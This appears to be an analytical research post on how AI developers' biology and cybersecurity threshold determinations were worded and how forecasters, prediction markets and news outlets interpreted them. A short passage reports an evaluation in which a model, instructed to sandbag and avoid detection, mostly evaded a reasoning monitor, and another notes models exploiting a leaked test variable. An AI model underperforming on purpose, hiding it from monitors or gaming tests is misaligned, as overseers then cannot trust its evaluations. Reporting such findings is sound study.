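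At the start of the same card's chapter on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that it had determined Astra "reaches" the High level in biology. A reader who stopped there would mistake the precaution for a finding. OpenAI used similar language for its next models in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes its determination that both models "meet" the High threshold in biology and notes that their scores on the High-level tests had fallen slightly. The stronger verb is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had settled the question. A controlled laboratory trial with models from mid-2025 had not settled it either, since it showed no clear overall advantage for novices.

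OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach Critical in biology. Astra fell short on all four current tests, in which a model must predict results such as how mutations change a protein or which mutations will appear as a virus evolves. On one test it scored 0.528, almost exactly the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and below the threshold of 0.600.

Deliberate underperformance could undermine a negative verdict like this. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate failures. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra can therefore hide knowledge when instructed to, but these results don't show that it did so in the biology tests. Even so, a forecaster should probably give a negative verdict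 on Astra somewhat less weight than the same verdict on an earlier model.

### Biology at Anthropic

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without determining that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them. In one of its trials, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to the model reportedly scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. Anthropic had associated serious additional risk with a five-fold uplift. A forecaster who took the safeguards as proof of a five-fold uplift would have assumed about twice the uplift that the trial found.

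Even that comparison needs care, because the control group's score limits how high the ratio can go. If people without the model score 25%, people with it can score at most four times as high, however good the model is. A five-fold threshold can be reached only if the control group scores 20% or less. Because the trial measured written plans, it also doesn't show how much the model would help with laboratory work.

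In 2026, Anthropic used two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The verdict "threshold likely crossed" in the third-party notes on Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, concerns CB-1. "Likely" implies a probability above 50%, but a forecaster would still have to guess how far above.

In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the models had not crossed CB-2. It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two statements are compatible because CB-2 at the time required damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Anthropic changed the definition in July and lists the change in its August Risk Report, together with a new threshold for automated AI research.

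Anthropic made a stronger statement when it filed for a stock-market listing in October. It wrote that its most capable models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give meaningful assistance to people trying to develop such weapons, according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Although "have demonstrated" sounds like the positive finding that was missing in 2025, companies write these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A company has much more to lose by leaving out a risk than by overstating it, so asymmetric loss applies here too, with investors in place of victims. "Meaningful assistance" is also a weaker standard than the significant help that CB-1 requires.

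A risk assessment can also be revised for reasons that have little to do with capability. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the missing filters in its August Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. Missing filters make misuse easier, but they are not evidence that a model knows more biology. Anyone tracking capability would have to separate changes in safeguards from changes in capability before treating such a revision as new data.

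### Cybersecurity: from precaution to finding

In February 2026, OpenAI treated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model it had given that status. It called the decision a precaution, since it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

Five months later, OpenAI was still using precautionary language. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it wrote that it was "treating" three models as High in both cybersecurity and biology: Sol, its new flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and most economical of the three. A forecaster who charted only the High label would place all three at the same level.

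OpenAI was firmer that its models fell short of Critical. In the preview version of the card, it reported that Sol and Terra could find flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out autonomous attacks on hardened targets from start to finish. In July, OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI still described Sol as "assessed at the High (rather than Critical) threshold". It had changed its verb from "treating" to "assessed", but cited no new test of whether Sol met High.

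In the same post, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". A hurried reader could easily take "determined" to mean that the models had this capability, but OpenAI had determined only that they might.

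OpenAI's September decision was a positive finding. On 1 September it wrote that its investigation had led it "to conclude that Astra meets the critical threshold", and it repeated the claim in the system card two days later. OpenAI used precautionary language for biology in that card, so it could have done the same for cybersecurity if it had merely been unable to rule out the capability. It also described tests that Astra could have failed.

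In the most important of these tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and ordinary research tools, then monitored it for safety without suggesting ideas. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had broken into a browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

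The check on the browser version illustrates the difference between a finding and a precaution. OpenAI could have stopped at the first success if it had only needed a reason for caution, but its experts found a reason to doubt that success and tested the model again under harder conditions.

On Sandbox Bench, an internal set of 22 software targets, Astra succeeded on ten and Sol on one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown, so Astra could hardly have memorised the answers.

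Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one suite, while Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

This result appears to conflict with a threshold that refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular may have used a stricter standard of hardening than OpenAI did. Astra may also have had less time or fewer assistants in Irregular's tests, in which case the difference would be an elicitation gap. OpenAI did not reconcile the two results in the card.

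In November, OpenAI judged that its next models also met Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts in a test based on recent browser flaws, up from 31.5% for the September model. Yet Irregular, the outside tester, again saw no successful attack on a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

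The August flag probably did not come months before the crossing, although the earlier cost model allows for that. The finding came only 25 days after the flag, and OpenAI spent those days testing the same model. Astra may already have had the capability on 7 August, unless it gained the decisive skills from further training that month. The delay therefore reflects how long it takes to gather evidence, and a forecaster should not read it as a rate of progress.

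### The seven months from High to Critical

OpenAI's High classification in February was a precaution, whereas its Critical classification in September was a finding, so the February date is a less reliable guide to when its models crossed the threshold. The September date is fairly firm. If OpenAI was right in July that Sol was below Critical, its released models crossed that threshold between Sol and Astra, whose system cards appeared eight weeks apart.

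The earlier date is much less certain. With a cost ratio of 0.1 and an uncertainty of one doubling, a flag can precede the crossing by up to about five months. On those assumptions, OpenAI's models might not have reached High until July, and the step to Critical would have taken about two months. If weak testing instead led OpenAI to miss an earlier model that had already reached High, the step took more than seven months.

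New tests are unlikely to narrow this range. OpenAI has retired two evaluations that it used to test for High capability in cybersecurity, because models now score too well on them. They can no longer distinguish a model that just reaches High from one far beyond it. To narrow the range, OpenAI would have to run GPT-5.3-Codex through tests closer to the definition of High, and it has little practical reason to do this for an outdated model.

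The seven-month figure would be misleading as a general rule, as biology shows. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, so a forecaster applying that figure would have predicted Critical for February 2026. In November 2026, 16 months after the first flag, OpenAI still placed its newest models at High. Part of the difference may come from OpenAI flagging biology early. The step from High to Critical may also differ in size between the two areas, since the Framework doesn't make it equal.

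A forecaster can better date the crossing of a capability threshold when a developer judges that one model falls below it and the next reaches it. OpenAI made such judgements about self-improvement, its term for the use of AI to speed up AI research. In September it determined that Astra did not reach the High threshold, and in November it determined that GPT-6.2 Astra did. If both judgements are right, the crossing happened between two releases less than 11 weeks apart. However, OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first such model it had released externally, so an unreleased model may have crossed the threshold earlier.

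### How test results become conclusions

Outsiders can check a determination only if the developer explains why its test results support it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the Framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. The critique therefore refers readers to the system cards, where it finds the evaluations "a mixed bag". The cards contain many more results but often omit the reasoning that connects a result to the verdict.

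Astra's card leaves part of the reasoning behind both its positive and its negative verdicts unexplained. For cybersecurity, OpenAI gave the definition of Critical, the results and its conclusion, but did not explain how many systems count as "many", or why successes against a browser and an operating system outweigh Irregular's failures on fully hardened targets. For Critical in biology, OpenAI admitted that setting thresholds for three of the four tests was difficult, and it based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It said that a score of 0.60 on protein prediction would have caused concern, but not why that score marks the point at which a model could help an expert design a new pathogen.

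OpenAI disclosed a flaw in one test. Models had to pick the one protein in a group of five that would bind to a target, without knowing that there was only one. Some interim versions worked this out from a variable in the test software whose name included "single_true". Astra scored 0% on the test, while Sol had scored 7.6%. OpenAI had used the test to help judge whether models were Critical, but has now retired it.

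According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of Anthropic's Risk Report but agreed that the risk is low. An outside reviewer can accept a conclusion for its own reasons, so METR's agreement does not show that Anthropic's argument is sound.

Developers have a reasonable defence for withholding some information. OpenAI keeps its detailed biological attack scenarios private because they could help an attacker, and shares them with selected outside reviewers. But a developer could state its estimated probability that a model meets a threshold, or which result would have changed its mind, without revealing anything about weapons.

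OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) made a small improvement by separating the evaluations that informed each verdict from "additional informational assessments", in cybersecurity as well as biology. This separation shows readers which tests counted, but not how much each one counted.

### Outcomes so far

The table sorts the determinations by what later evidence showed about the capability. "In doubt" refers to the claim that the model had the capability. The developer usually did not make that claim.

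| Date | Determination | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | OpenAI: models "on the cusp" of High in biology | Unsettled | The next models received precautionary flags |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | In doubt | Uplift about half the five-fold line; no clear novice advantage in the laboratory trial |
| July–August 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 treated as High in biology | In doubt | No clear novice advantage with models of that period |
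| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High in cybersecurity | Unsettled | No later finding about this model |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview "likely" past CB-1 | Unsettled | Stronger wording in October, in a legal filing |
| June 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos 5 not past CB-2 | Unsettled | Definition changed by July |
| July 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol not Critical in cybersecurity | Unsettled | OpenAI repeated the verdict in August; no independent confirmation |
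| August 2026 | OpenAI: Critical in cybersecurity not ruled out for Astra | Confirmed by OpenAI | Positive finding in September; mixed outside results |
| September 2026 | OpenAI: Astra treated as High in biology | Unsettled | Firmer wording in November, slightly lower scores |

The laboratory trial leaves the capability in doubt but does not rule it out, because it tested particular people on particular tasks, and better-trained users might have got more out of the same models. The developers' decisions may also have been right even if the models lacked the capability, since they had to act before anyone knew whether the models had it.

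Only one precautionary flag has a fairly clear outcome, and the developer that raised it also judged whether it was right. A forecaster might start with no view on how often flags prove right, treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one flag proves right, her estimate rises to 67%, with a 95% range of 16% to 99%. Four more flags would change that range to 4% to 64% if all were false alarms, or to 54% to nearly 100% if all proved right. These ranges assume that the cases are independent, which may not hold for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, since OpenAI flagged them within weeks of each other on similar evidence.

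To apply Bayes' rule, a forecaster needs the false-alarm rate, which is the share of models below the threshold that were flagged anyway. The share of flags that prove right is not enough to calculate it, because the forecaster must also know how many unflagged models were truly below the threshold. For those models too, the main evidence is the developer's own verdict.

Correct flags are also easier to confirm than false alarms are to rule out. A single successful attack can prove that a model has a cyber capability, but no failed test can prove that it lacks one. Developers can also test attacks on software directly, while in biology they depend on proxies. A correct flag in cybersecurity therefore has a good chance of being confirmed, while a false alarm in biology may stay unsettled indefinitely. A forecaster who counted only the settled cases would overestimate how reliable flags are.

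## How forecasters, prediction markets and journalists used the statements

Forecasters, traders and journalists had to interpret these statements long before anyone could check what the flagged models could do. Some took the safeguards as proof of the capability, others kept the developer's qualification that the finding was precautionary, and a few did both in the same piece.

### The 2025 biological forecast

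*AI and biological risk*, a forecast posted online after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, gives median dates for four capabilities. Its author thought AI could already help experts acquire and use known biological weapons, and expected it to help novices do the same by late 2025. The author expected AI to help experts develop novel biological weapons by late 2026 and novices by early 2028.

The author could cite a positive finding about experts, because OpenAI had written that o3 and o4-mini could help them plan how to reproduce a known threat. No developer had made such a finding about novices, so the author quoted OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning, its admission that it had no definitive evidence about GPT-5, and Anthropic's statement that it could not clearly rule out the risk for Claude Opus 4. The author concluded that models were probably "not quite there yet" but no more than a few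 months away.

Someone who took the flags as measurements would have dated the capability to May or July 2025. The chosen date is several months later, so this is a less crude form of over-reading. Adding the five-month lead from the earlier cost model gives a similar date, either October 2025 counting from Anthropic's flag or December counting from OpenAI's first one.

The limit of "a few months" is harder to defend, because the lead is almost 19 months at the top of that model's range. Anthropic's May 2025 flag would then be compatible with a crossing in December 2026.

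The author had little other evidence. OpenAI's o3 had scored 43.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests laboratory troubleshooting, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. But the author warned that this score does not translate directly into real-world ability, and noted that nobody had run a trial of influenza synthesis with the leading models. The author turned to the companies' statements because the test results were hard to interpret, so the statements probably had a large influence on the date.

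The post also describes Anthropic's safety levels as "general capability thresholds" and places a model at ASL-3 once it has reached the matching capability. Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards without concluding that its model had reached that capability. A reader could wrongly infer that it had, an error the post mostly avoids elsewhere.

The date for novel weapons came from a different method. METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate. Assuming that this would double every four months, the author expected models to complete eight-hour tasks half the time by about April 2026, and 80% of the time by December. The author assumed that a model this reliable could help experts with novel research, but called time horizons very weak proxies for biological ability. This estimate could be badly wrong, but a safety margin would not be the cause.

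The author planned to use these dates in a later forecast of catastrophic risk, where over-reading would have a large effect. The post cites a survey in which biologists put the annual risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe at 0.3%. Their estimate rose to 2.3% for a scenario in which trials showed that AI substantially helps non-experts. A forecaster who took a flag as proof of that scenario would use 2.3%. If she instead gave the scenario a 37% chance, as in the earlier worked example, her estimate would be about 1.0%.

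### The Manifold dispute

Prediction markets usually have to settle on yes or no, which leaves little room for an answer like "probably not quite yet". Manifold's play-money market *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* used Anthropic's definition of ASL-3. Its creator, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, was to settle it by his own judgement, giving large weight to Anthropic's statements. It resolved YES on 23 May 2025, the day after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.

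One trader objected, quoting Anthropic's statement that its measures were "precautionary and provisional". The trader had thought the market was about whether a model would have ASL-3 capabilities, but Anthropic had only decided to apply ASL-3 safeguards. Someone replied that having to deploy the precautions makes a model ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!"

The answer depends on what "ASL-3" refers to. The market quoted an early version of Anthropic's policy, which applied the term to systems that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show low-level autonomous capabilities. The objection is right about the misuse half of that definition, since Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 met it. By 2025, however, Anthropic was using "ASL-3" for a set of safeguards, and a model under those safeguards could naturally be called an ASL-3 model. The reply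 is also a sensible rule for action, but following it provides no new evidence about the model.

Neither comment mentioned the other half of the definition, "low-level autonomous capabilities", which Mowshowitz had interpreted to include anything that would tempt reasonable people to give a model real tasks with real stakes. Anthropic said that Opus 4 could work autonomously for hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). Mowshowitz could have resolved the market YES on that basis without taking a view on biological weapons.

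The result is therefore a poor record of when a biological capability arrived. The rules allowed a percentage in cases of genuine uncertainty, though Mowshowitz had set a high bar for using one. A percentage would have been closer to what Anthropic had said.

### Forecasts of an announcement

Other questions avoided the argument over capability because they were about what a company would report. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), on the public forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether OpenAI would report a score of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks by the end of 2025. One copy of the page shows a community prediction of 40%.

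That figure is the chance of an announcement, not the chance that a model would have the capability. At the flag rates in the earlier worked example (95% for models above the threshold, 40% for those below), a forecaster who gives the capability a 20% chance should give the announcement a 51% chance. A forecaster who is certain that no model would reach the threshold should still give the announcement a 40% chance.

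The 40% also came from only nine people, whose forecasts ranged from 25% to 65%. Eight people answered the corresponding Metaculus question on cybersecurity, and six answered the one on model autonomy. With so few forecasters, one or two can change the result a lot.

Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025. Its dates came from a single person, who forecast 14 April 2026 for High in biology and chemistry and 16 August 2027 for Critical. About two weeks after the question opened, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High. If that counts as a report that a system "has achieved" High, the forecast was nine months late. If only firmer language counts, the event might not have come until September 2026, when OpenAI wrote that Astra "reaches" High, and the forecast was five months early. The two readings put the event 14 months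 apart, which is longer than most of the leads in the cost model.

After the release of GPT-5, *AI and biological risk* quoted platform forecasts of a 65% chance that OpenAI would report High by the end of 2025 and a 37% chance that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system. Both companies had already applied the relevant safeguards, so both figures should have been close to 100% if safeguards were enough for the questions to resolve YES. The forecasters may also have doubted that a precaution would count, or they may have stopped updating.

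### From an announcement back to a capability

The clearest case of over-reading came when analysts scored a much larger survey. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) described a survey of 421 people that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. It included the same question about OpenAI reporting High, and the median answer was 30%. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the question would resolve as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework that defined the score.

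Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, nevertheless recorded the answer as Yes in its later review, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It suggested that the forecasts had been too low because forecasters underestimated how much language models could help non-experts create such weapons, and wrote that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar".

This reasoning treats a company's announcement as proof of a capability. OpenAI's flags in 2025 were precautions, and it still had no positive finding on novices in September 2026. The forecasters may have judged the models correctly but underestimated OpenAI's caution. They may also have made no mistake, since events with a 30% probability happen three times in ten. Epoch AI did hedge by writing "seems", and it also cited a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts had underestimated uplift.

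The scoring decision changes the penalty a forecaster receives. The Brier score, a common penalty for probability forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. A forecast of 30% incurs a penalty of 0.49 if the answer is Yes, 0.09 if it is No, and normally none if the question is judged ambiguous. Anyone using the survey to judge whether forecasters are too slow to expect biological risks would get a different answer in each case.

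The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, did something similar on a smaller scale. Its scenario of rapid AI progress, *AI 2027*, included a model in late 2025 that could offer terrorists substantial help with designing biological weapons. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group judged biological capabilities to be "on track" because OpenAI had moved to High and Anthropic to ASL-3. Those decisions are some evidence for the prediction, since they show that the companies had become more worried, but they do not show that a model could give the help described in the scenario.

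The biological forecast had earlier noted that its own late-2025 date matched *AI 2027*. That match and the later grade both relied on the same precautions by the same two companies, so they are closer to one piece of evidence for the scenario than two.

Plotting the dates of these precautionary flags as points on a capability curve would make the error harder to spot, because the points would omit the qualifications. Clear examples are hard to find, but the table in Epoch AI's review comes close, since it lists a rise in biological risk from Medium to High as something that happened in 2025.

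### News reports

News reports on Claude Opus 4 differed in whether they included Anthropic's qualification. Axios reported that Anthropic considered the model so powerful that it was "classifying it as a Level 3", meaning a significantly higher risk. It did not mention that Anthropic had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. eWeek later wrote that Anthropic had put security measures in place "given the model's higher risk", which makes the risk sound established.

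Other journalists included the qualification. The Texas broadcaster NBC DFW put it in the summary at the top of its story. For TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo asked Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, about it. Kaplan said the company was not "claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky" but could not rule the risk out. Perrigo added that Anthropic might return the model to weaker safeguards if further tests allowed it, which would make little sense if the safeguards proved that the model had the capability.

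Coverage of ChatGPT agent shows that a news story can include the qualification and still leave many readers unaware of it. The headline of Fortune's story, Nolan's *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (2025), ended with "dangerous bioweapon development". In the second paragraph, Nolan wrote that the High classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. Nolan reported only further down that OpenAI called its decision precautionary and had no definitive evidence of this ability. Someone who read only the top of the story would have thought OpenAI had established that the model could do this.

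IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk* (2025) opened by saying that OpenAI had "officially classified" the product as a high bio-risk tool. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* quoted OpenAI's sentence about the missing evidence in full. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) kept the words "treating" and "potentially" but omitted that sentence, even though it quoted Transformer on another point. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explained the classification in *Risky Business* as a belief that "there is a risk" of meaningful help to novices. That paraphrase is fair and takes only one clause, so lack of space is a weak reason for dropping the qualification.

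Some of the loose wording came from an OpenAI employee. *GPT Agent is standing by* puts OpenAI's careful statement next to a post by Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company. Barak called ChatGPT agent the first model "we classified as 'High' capability for biorisk", and wrote that the risk was "very real". In the same series of comments, which Nolan also quoted, he said that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, so a reporter could use his comments to present the risk as either established or uncertain.

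OpenAI's own claim about Astra changed between August and September 2026. The Indian newspaper Mint quoted the August statement that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, but then twice called this "a designation", a slip that Help Net Security avoided.

*OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, gave readers evidence for the positive finding OpenAI made in September. It quoted OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step guidance. But the story began with the need for extra safety measures and described Astra as the first model to trigger tougher safeguards. It did not explain that OpenAI had moved from being unable to rule the capability out to concluding that Astra had it. Coverage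 that focuses on safeguards can therefore obscure a real finding as well as exaggerate a precaution.

Policy advice may repeat the same wording. In June 2025, eWeek reported that a group of AI experts saw growing evidence of a link between AI and biological weapons, partly because developers had reported "capability jumps". That inference was sounder if the jumps were rises in test scores than if they included precautionary flags, in which case the experts would have counted the developers' uncertainty as evidence of capability.

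### What timeline forecasts use instead

The best-known forecasts of AI progress rely mostly on inputs other than threshold determinations, so over-reading those determinations matters less than it otherwise would. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it estimated that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. It calculated this from benchmark scores, time horizons, revenue, company valuations, computing power and the speed-up of AI research. The biological flags affected one qualitative grade but not the 65% estimate.

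In its August 2026 update, the group forecast when AI would become so good at coding that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI. It extrapolated from time horizons, revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers). It did not use threshold determinations either, although OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement concerns a closely related ability.

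Coding uplift got the most weight. One of the forecasters estimated it at a factor of 2 and expected the excess over 1 to double every five months until uplift reached a factor of 20. Growing the excess from 1 to 19 would take a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. The starting value is uncertain because a survey of Anthropic's staff suggested a factor of 4, while a METR study suggested between 1.04 and 1.2. People may overestimate how much AI helps them, but that bias is unrelated to a developer's safety margin.

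Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, also moved away from developers' risk levels, although she thought she had done fine on the survey's questions about them. For 2026, she gave numerical forecasts in Planned Obsolescence for METR's time horizon, Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, company revenue and two measures of public opinion. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* similarly lists benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion as the subjects of that year's survey.

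These measures avoid overestimating capability, but some could lead forecasters to underestimate it. Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon reported by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she expected METR to need new tasks to measure even that. At her 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to measure accurately, though she guessed that its true value would be about 40 hours. A forecaster who entered the highest figure METR could measure as the true horizon would be treating a lower bound as an exact value.

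### How common the error is and how far it moves forecasts

These cases show that careful people sometimes read too much into a precautionary finding, but they are a handful of conspicuous examples about a few models, so they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens. Measuring how often news stories dropped the qualification would require a representative sample of all the coverage.

The cases also don't show how far a flag moved anyone's forecast. *AI and biological risk* does not include a date estimated before the flags, or say what the date would have been without them. The Metaculus figures don't show this either, because a flag can itself resolve a question about what OpenAI will report. A rise from 40% to 65% after a flag might mean only that forecasters had become more confident that the question would resolve YES.

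A randomised experiment could measure the effect. Researchers would give three groups of forecasters the same test results. One group would also read a developer's statement that "we could not rule it out", another would read "the model meets the threshold", and the third would read no statement. Each forecaster would estimate the probability that the model has the capability and when the next threshold will be reached. If the first two groups gave nearly the same answers, the first group would be reading the precaution as a finding. The difference between the first and third groups would show how far the precautionary statement moved forecasts.

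## Controlled trials with forecasts recorded beforehand

In the summer of 2025, researchers tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work, and 77 forecasters predicted the result before seeing it. Most expected the models to help much more than they did. The forecasters made these predictions after the first precautionary flags in biology, so the flags may have caused the error, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

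### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a US nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models, and the other 76 to use the internet only.

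Participants then worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. Three core tasks represented steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had submitted them.

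This design matches OpenAI's High threshold much more closely than troubleshooting questions do. The participants resembled the novices in OpenAI's definition, and internet access with AI tools blocked reasonably approximates the tools of 2021. The models also ran without their safety filters, so refusals should have mattered less than they would for an ordinary user.

Participants could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 safeguards a month before the trial began. They could use GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks, so the trial provides little evidence about that model. Because they could switch between models at will, the trial does not give a separate result for any model.

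Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, notes that one or two lucky participants could swing a result based on so few successes.

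The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the trial's five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without models. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises a novice's chance of completing a typical task 1.42-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helps. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

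The trial was too small for the success rates it found. Hong and colleagues had planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to succeed. At the observed rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Those figures limit how far the lack of a significant difference should move a forecaster. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that models double the odds of success or make no difference. If a trial of a useless model would produce a significant result 5% of the time, a non-significant result lowers the probability of a doubling only from 50% to 40%. If the alternative to no difference is a tripling, its probability falls from 50% to 22%.

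### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median forecasts. The table compares them with the trial team's planning assumption and the result. The last column divides the rate with models by the rate without them.

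| | Internet only | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, biosecurity experts came next, and virologists were furthest away. None of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant, although this order held in more than three-quarters of their resampled data sets.

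The virologists' forecasts look better when judged on the effect of AI alone. Their medians imply that models raise the success rate by a third, which is closer to the result than the superforecasters' doubling and very close to the pooled estimate of 1.42. Their main mistake was to think that nearly a third of novices could do the work without AI. Perhaps people who have done laboratory work for years forget how hard it was to learn. This comparison is rough because the ratio of two medians can differ from the ratio a typical forecaster had in mind.

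The median forecast for the group with models was about 22 percentage points too high. About 12 of those points came from underestimating how hard the tasks were for novices, with or without AI. If the forecasters had known the true rate for the internet group and still expected models to multiply it by 2.25, they would have predicted 15% instead of 27%.

The remaining ten points reflect an overestimate of the models, chance variation in the trial, or both. The trial's 95% interval includes a ratio of 2.25, so the forecasters may have been less wrong about AI than the headline figures suggest.

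### Whether the flags caused the overestimate

Active Site first told the Institute about the trial in August 2025. By then, both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported precautionary findings about AI capabilities in biology. The forecasters could have known about these findings and taken them as evidence that models already gave novices substantial help.

Only the timing supports this explanation. The survey had no group of forecasters who were unaware of the flags, so nobody can compare forecasts made with and without knowledge of them. Parry and colleagues published the forecasters' numbers but not their reasons, and do not mention developers' announcements as a possible cause of the error.

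The flags can hardly explain the 12 points that came from the difficulty of the tasks, because a statement about what AI can do provides no information about people working without it. They could explain at most the other 10 points.

Even those ten points have several competing explanations. The trial team planned for a ratio of 2.15, almost the same as the forecasters' 2.25. The team had to choose its sample size before the trial began in June, which was before OpenAI's first biology flag but perhaps after Anthropic's decision in May. Hong and colleagues based their expectations on expert advice and pilot tests, and still made nearly the same mistake. They also cite research in which forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments in social science, where there were no announcements from AI developers to influence them.

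Test scores are probably the most important alternative explanation. Luca Righetti, a senior author on the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result implied a lower risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks alone. Someone who knew how far o3 had outscored expert virologists could easily have expected a large effect in the laboratory without ever having heard of a flag.

The scores also influenced the flags. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026), results like these contributed to the developers' decisions to add safeguards. Even if forecasters who paid more attention to the flags had made higher forecasts, the scores could have caused both. The scores were enough to produce the overestimate, though the flags may have added a little to it.

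### From test results to outbreak risk

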